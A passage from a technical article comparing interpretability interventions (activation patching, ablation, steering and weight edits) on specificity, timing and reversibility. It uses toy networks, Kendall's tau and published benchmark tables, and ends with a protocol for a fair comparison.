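Nothing in this network compensates for an intervention. Another unit can add compensation if it takes the value k = −0.5(a − 1) and the network emits 1 only when a + k is at least 1.5. This unit cancels half of any change in a before it reaches the output. A push of 0.8 now gives a + k = 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, which is below the threshold, so the effect fades. Without k, it would have been permanent. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the strength of such couplings correlated with how closely the weights of the two components align (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). Measuring this alignment could help an experimenter find likely compensators before intervening, although it doesn't distinguish components that oppose a signal from those that reinforce it.

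The network can't correct its own output either, whereas Llama-3.3-70B sometimes did so under steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that in 146 self-corrected answers, the internal features associated with self-correction were already active during the off-topic text and became less active as the correction approached.

The side effect here is a single number because there is only one other unit. In a larger network, the experimenter has to decide how to combine the changes in the other units. Suppose an intervention changes a by 0.4 and each of ten other units by 0.05. The side effect is 0.5 if we sum the changes, 0.16 if we take the length of the vector they form, and 0.05 if we take the largest. Divided by the target effect, these give 1.25, 0.4 and 0.13, so the same intervention can look worse than the whole-state patch or better than weak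 steering, depending on the measure. The leftover vector is also harder to find in a large network. Here it shrinks by half and keeps its direction, but the layers of a transformer can change it into a very different vector.

Finally, no combination of a and b causes trouble in this network, however unnatural it is. Suppose that in ordinary runs b is always below 1 by half as much as a is above it, as in (1.4, 0.8). Then a + 2b is always 3. Now add a unit

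u = max(0, a + 2b − 3.2)

which is inactive in every ordinary run. The whole-state patch leaves it at 0. The unit patch raises it to 0.2 and weak steering to 0.52, because neither (1.4, 1) nor (1.4, 1.16) ever occurs naturally. These are the divergent representations that Grant and colleagues describe, and they mention patching experiments that go much further, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15. By the original measure, the unit patch was perfectly specific and the whole-state patch was the least specific of the four. If u matters for the output, the whole-state patch is the safest way to set a to 1.4.

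## Whether the criteria rank methods consistently

In the two-unit network, adding one more unit was enough to turn the least specific way of setting a to 1.4 into the safest. Comparisons of real methods may be just as fragile. A ranking of methods can be consistent in three ways:

- The methods come in the same order for specificity, timing and reversibility.
- They come in the same order under different measures of one criterion, such as two tests for side effects.
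- They come in the same order in different models and on different tasks.

A user who cares about only one criterion still needs the last two kinds of consistency, because published tests rarely use the user's own model, task and measure.

### Counting swapped pairs

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. It compares every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. For n methods,

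τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose the ranking from fewest to most side effects is patching, ablation, steering, and the ranking from fastest to slowest recovery is ablation, patching, steering. Only one of the three pairs, patching and ablation, changes order, so Kendall's τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out that the share of pairs ordered differently is (1 − τ)/2, which is also 1/3 here.

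With few methods, a high tau is weak evidence that two criteria rank them consistently. Three methods have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings agree completely one time in six. Tau also ignores the size of differences, so a pair ranked in opposite orders counts the same whether the two methods' scores are almost equal or far apart.

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A user can then reject the dominated method without deciding how much each criterion matters. But dominance becomes rare as the number of criteria grows. If a separate coin toss decided which of two methods was better on each criterion, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three criteria, and once in 256 times with nine.

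### Four methods on nine properties

Specificity, timing and reversibility each have several meanings, so the table divides them into nine properties. "By definition" means no experiment is needed, "measured" means at least one study has tested the property in some network, and "unknown" means the studies described so far did not test it.

| | Patching | Ablation | Steering | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
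| Narrow site | By definition | By definition | By definition | By definition, but active on every input |
| Few side effects | Measured on related attributes | Measured on a few skills | Measured on dozens of behaviours | Measured mostly on related facts |
| Effect depends on direction | Measured against random subspaces | Measured in a few models | Measured, varies between models | Unknown |
| Fine control, in bits | Unknown | By definition at most 1 bit, if only on or off | Unknown | Unknown |
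| Exact start and end | By definition | By definition | By definition | By definition |
| Effect depends on the moment | Measured across layers | Measured in small networks | Measured across tokens | Measured in small networks |
| Carry-over after switch-off | Measured in a few tasks | Unknown | Measured | Unknown |
| State restored on a fresh run | By definition | By definition | By definition | By definition, if someone kept the old weights |
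| Behaviour returns while the change remains | Unknown | Measured, usually partial | Measured, rare | Measured after further training |

The properties that hold by definition hardly distinguish the methods. Only two rows contain measurements for all four methods, and those measurements come from different models, tasks and tests, so they don't give a ranking either.

No study seems to have measured all three criteria for all four methods on one model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tests 19 steering methods, two prompting methods and two fine-tuning methods with 15 measures. It doesn't include patching or ablation, or measure timing or reversal.

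The four columns also overlap. An MLP's output is a sum of columns w(j) of its last matrix, each multiplied by the activation a(j) of one neuron:

m = Σ a(j) w(j)

Adding cv to column j changes the output by a(j)cv, where a(j) is the activation of neuron j, so the edit is a steering vector that acts only when that neuron is active. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes such edits as an alternative to ordinary steering, which takes little compute and is reversible but acts in every context. The edit can be more selective, but the steering hook is easier to remove, so neither method is better on every criterion.

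Weight edits can also be as brief as steering. *DV-Lens* (2026) carries out ablation and steering on the columns themselves:

- ablation: w ← w − αu(uᵀw)
- steering: w ← w + α‖w‖u

where u is a direction of length 1. The edits stay in place while the model writes 16 tokens, and then the experimenters restore the columns exactly. They tried values of α from 0.25 to 8. At α = 1 the ablation removes the column's component along u, but at α = 8 it replaces that component with −7 times its original value. An "ablation" of that size sets the variable instead of erasing it.

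### Finding a concept and controlling it

A method can be good at detecting a concept in a model's activations and bad at making the model express it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Methods that needed training used 144 examples per concept.

For detection, the researchers measured the probability that a method gives a text containing the concept a higher score than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. A judge model rated how well the concept appeared (C), how relevant the answer was (I) and how fluent it was (F), each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

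score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer rated 0 on anything scores 0. These are the averages over models and layers for the nine methods that took both tests:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
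| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained to produce example answers | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main direction of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The detection and steering rankings agree on 22 of the 36 pairs of methods and disagree on 14, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.22. The three best detectors don't differ significantly in detection, but their steering scores range from 0.098 to 0.543. Choosing the autoencoder feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. A direction can separate texts about a concept from other texts without being one that later layers use when the model writes.

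An earlier study found a similar problem with weight edits. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed that the layer identified by causal tracing is no guide to where an edit works best. Causal tracing was the usual way to find the layer that stores a fact, which seemed the natural layer to edit. It is a form of denoising in which the experimenter corrupts the prompt with random noise and restores one activation at a time.

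The two layers can differ because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose tracing shows that it already carries "Rome" after layer 6. An edit at layer 9 can still add a vector that leads to "Paris", because later layers read the sum. The edit has to be made where the new answer can still reach the output, which need not be where tracing finds the old one.

More recent work suggests that some kinds of localisation do help with editing. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, used a steering vector v to decide which attention heads and MLP neurons to edit. They computed the cosine g between v and each component's average output, then gave the component a rank-one edit of size

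λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / r

where t is a threshold and r limits the total amount of editing. With t = 0.1 and r = 0.1, a component with a cosine of 0.3 gets an edit of size 2, one with −0.2 gets −1, and one with 0.05 gets none.

The edits beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning, at equal performance on other tasks. The comparison is with steering, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right components. It also doesn't measure how long the effects last, and Glass and colleagues showed that later fine-tuning can undo much of the effect of steering built into the weights. The method with the better trade-off between target effect and side effects may therefore not have the more lasting effect.

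### When the measure changes the order

Patching results depend on the measure of success. Suppose component A adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" on prompts where "Rome" and "Paris" start with equal logits, and component B adds 3 on prompts where "Rome" starts 7 below "Paris". If these are the only possible answers, A raises the probability of "Rome" from 50% to 88%, and B raises it from 0.1% to 1.8%. B therefore has a larger effect than A on the logit difference but a smaller one on probability. B has no effect on accuracy, because "Paris" is still the more likely answer.

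Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the results conflict. The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. They cite a 2023 finding by Zhang and Nanda that a model can still complete the prompt correctly with slightly less noise than the original tracing experiments used. A patch then has little damage to repair, so every site looks unimportant.

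Scores for whole circuits have a similar problem. In *MIB*, the experimenters keep a circuit's connections intact and patch everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt. They measure how much of the model's behaviour remains:

f = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" is the model with everything patched. The experimenters compute f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

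The two summaries can disagree because f can exceed 1, for example when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Suppose one method finds circuits with f = 1 at almost every size, and another finds circuits with f = 1.3. Their CPRs are about 1 and 1.3, and their CMDs are about 0 and 0.3. The second method is therefore better by CPR but worse by CMD. *MIB* treats both measures as valid, because a researcher may want either the components that help with a task or a faithful account of everything the model does.

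Averaging over layers can also change the order. One test in *MIB* uses multiple-choice science questions and patches the variable that holds the answer. The score is the percentage of patches after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| What the experimenter patches | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 88 | 94 |
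| Selected single dimensions | 82 | 99 |
| Selected principal components | 78 | 98 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 70 | 89 |
| The whole vector | 63 | 100 |

Patching the whole vector ranks last by average score but first by best-layer score. It copies every variable at the site, so it works well only where nothing else interferes. Tau between the average and best-layer columns is −0.2. It is 0.8 for another variable in the same test, the position of the right answer in the list.

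Rankings by two measures of side effects can differ just as much. Yang and colleagues report how much relevance and fluency Gemma-2-2B lost under nine steering methods on English prompts. The rankings by these two losses place 18 pairs of methods in the same order and 18 in the opposite order, so tau is 0. Part of the conflict comes from differences in how strongly the methods steered the model. Each method ran at the setting with the best overall score, and the difference of averages, which reduced relevance the least, also had the weakest effect on the target.

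In the same results, prompting clearly dominated six of the nine steering methods, with more effect on the target and smaller losses of both relevance and fluency. The other three had more effect than prompting but did more damage, so a user who needs a strong effect might still choose one of them. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven measures of side effects and found no steering method, in either of their two models, that had more effect than prompting without more side effects.

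The ranking of methods seems to depend less on which model does the judging than on what is judged. *MetaSteer* (2026) had three judge models score the same answers. Some judges gave lower scores than others, but the order of the methods remained stable.

### Other models, tasks and settings

Rankings can be stable within a family of models. In the *AXBENCH* comparison, the steering scores of nine methods at layer 20 had a tau of 0.89 between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These models have the same developer and similar designs, so consistency is easier to achieve between them than between less similar models.

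Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested steering on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared two ways of making a model perform a task, such as translation, without examples in the prompt. Both change the activation at one layer:

h ← αh + λv

A task vector replaces the activation (α = 0), as a patch does, while a function vector, the kind Shih and colleagues used, is added to it (α = 1), as in ordinary steering. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which each method exceeded a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

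| | 50% of normal accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |

Replacement (task vectors) works better with default settings, but addition (function vectors) works better after tuning. However, function vectors were tuned more. At each layer, the researchers tried up to eight numbers of attention heads and eight strengths and kept the best result, while task vectors had no setting except the layer. Picking the best of up to 64 results on 50 test items favours function vectors even if their true accuracy is no higher. Function vectors also worked better on average in models with further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, while task vectors worked worse.

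The ranking of patching methods also differs between models. Exact edge patching measures the effect of each connection separately, while faster methods estimate it. On the task of completing the sentence about John's gift, exact patching had the best CMD in GPT-2 small, 0.02. In Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, it scored 0.49, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits, while a fast approximation scored 0.01. *MIB* suggests that the experimenters used too few examples for exact patching, or that effects measured one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many connections together.

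The replacement value matters too. One of the fast methods came in three versions, which estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, with its mean, or with a value learned to do as little harm as possible. These are their CMDs on the same task:

| Replacement | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.19 |
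| Learned value | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Two of the three pairs of methods swap order between GPT-2 and Qwen, so Kendall's tau is −1/3. The differences in Qwen are small, so it is safer to conclude only that the large advantage of contrasting prompts in GPT-2 disappears in Qwen. All the final scores came from patching with contrasting prompts, which favours circuits found the same way.

The ranking of methods can depend as much on the task as on the model. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared methods for inserting ten topics, such as yoga and coffee, into four models' answers to 210 open-ended prompts. It matched the methods by strength, measured as the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. The logit lens and the tuned lens, which push the activation towards particular words in the vocabulary, were usually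 the most successful. They inserted the topic roughly 50% and 60% of the time while the text stayed about as coherent as normal. Steering vectors, probes and autoencoders needed larger changes. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods.

The experimenters counted an intervention as successful if the topic word appeared, which favors methods that make particular words more likely. They could not use the logit lens to make a model write in French, because no short list of words can represent a language. Across French, religious speech and gendered language, prompting was usually the best method, but not always.

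The ranking of methods can also change with the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues repeated their English test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For the nine steering methods in Gemma-2-2B, tau between English and the average of the other languages is 0.61 for the target effect but −0.06 for lost relevance. The difference of averages reduced relevance least in English but ranked sixth in the other languages. Several methods have nearly equal losses outside English, so part of this change is probably noise. Still, the ranking by side effects in one language is a poor guide to the ranking in another, even when the target effects transfer.

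Shih and colleagues found that flipping the hidden bit worked in both versions of their state-tracking task, but that ablation results differed between the versions. They looked for the connections that carry the edited bit to the next state. In one version, ablating a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and ablating a route of four connections removed 69%. How narrow an effective ablation can be therefore depends on how the network spreads the computation, even if the variable is equally easy to edit.

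### One score or a profile

A single weighted score appeals to users because they have to choose one method. They will trade side effects against reversibility anyway, and setting the weights makes that trade-off explicit. A score can also reveal a pattern that individual measures hide. Yang and colleagues found steering methods that beat prompting on particular abilities, and only the average showed that none had a larger effect than prompting without also doing more damage overall.

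The weights can decide the winner, however. In this invented example, two methods have scores out of 10:

| | Specificity | Timing | Reversibility | Equal weights | 80% specificity, 10% each for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Weight edit | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5.7 | 8.0 |

The ranking can also depend on how different measures are put on one scale. Suppose method A loses 0.1 points of fluency and 10 points of mathematics, and method B loses 0.2 and 6. Dividing each loss by the largest loss on that measure gives A a total of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and B a total of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so A ranks higher because its total loss is smaller. Now add a method C that loses 0.4 and 10. A's total becomes 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and B's becomes 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so B now ranks above A, although neither method has changed.

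Another objection to a single score, besides the choice of weights, is that the methods are used to answer different questions. A high average doesn't mean that ablation can make a model write French, or that a steering vector can test whether a component is necessary. On this view, each method needs a profile that lists its results separately. *MIB* takes a step in this direction by scoring the search for circuits separately from the search for variables.

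The profile is the better choice for comparing patching, ablation, steering and weight edits, because their purposes differ and many of the results are missing. A score makes sense once the purpose is fixed, for example when a company wants to choose among steering methods for one chatbot. Even then, limits on the criteria are often easier to justify than weights. The company could reject every method that lowers ability test scores by more than three points or can't be switched off between conversations, then pick the remaining one with the strongest target effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* used a loss limit of this kind to choose steering strengths.

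### A fair comparison

An experiment on all four methods could start from a single site, such as the output m of one MLP at the last token of "Colosseum". The four interventions would be:

- **Patching:** replace m with the output at the same place in the Louvre run.
- **Ablation:** replace m with its average over many landmarks.
- **Steering:** add the average difference between landmarks in Paris and in Rome.
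- **Weight edit:** change the MLP's last matrix so that "Colosseum" produces an output that leads to "Paris".

Each one turns m into some new output m\*, so the experimenter can adjust all of them with the same formula:

m′ = m + s(m\* − m)

At s = 0 nothing changes, and at s = 1 the intervention has its full size. For the weight edit, s multiplies the change to the matrix. The rest of the protocol could run as follows:

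1. **Choose a target effect that every method can reach.** Ablation erases a variable while the others can set it, so "the model answers Paris" would exclude ablation from the start. Lowering the probability of "Rome" from 90% to 50% is possible for all four. Repeating the test at 70% and 30% would show whether the order depends on the size of the effect.
2. **Match the strength.** Adjust s on one set of prompts until each method reaches the target, and test it on another set. Every method should get the same number of attempts at tuning. A method that never reaches the target should stay in the results as a failure. The report should also give the length of the change and the KL divergence on unrelated text, since methods with equal target effects can differ in both.
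3. **Fix the list of side effects in advance.** It should include other facts about the Colosseum, the locations of other landmarks, general skills and fluency. Each method also needs its own control, such as a patch from an unrelated prompt, the ablation or addition of a random direction, or a random weight change of the same size.
4. **Use the same window.** All four interventions can act during the pass that processes the prompt and then stop. For the weight edit, the experimenter loads the edited matrix for that pass and restores the old one afterwards. The edit may still act on other tokens of the prompt, which counts as a side effect. A second test can leave each intervention on while the model writes.
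5. **Measure what remains after switch-off.** Record the target effect and the side effects 1, 10 and 50 tokens later. Then continue the text in three ways: with the altered cache, with a recomputed cache, and from the original prompt with the altered text deleted. The differences show how much of the effect is in the cache and how much is in the words.
6. **Measure recovery while the intervention is on.** A second run with later components held at their original outputs shows how much the network compensates.
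7. **Repeat the experiment in several model families and on several tasks.** Draw new samples from the test prompts many times and recompute each order. If patching and steering swap places in 40% of the samples, they should count as tied.

Matching the windows helps compare the mechanisms, but it makes the weight edit unlike the edits people use in practice, which stay in place for months. A company choosing between a hook and an edited model would also need results for each method as the company would run it. Those results could rank the methods differently without contradicting the matched experiment.
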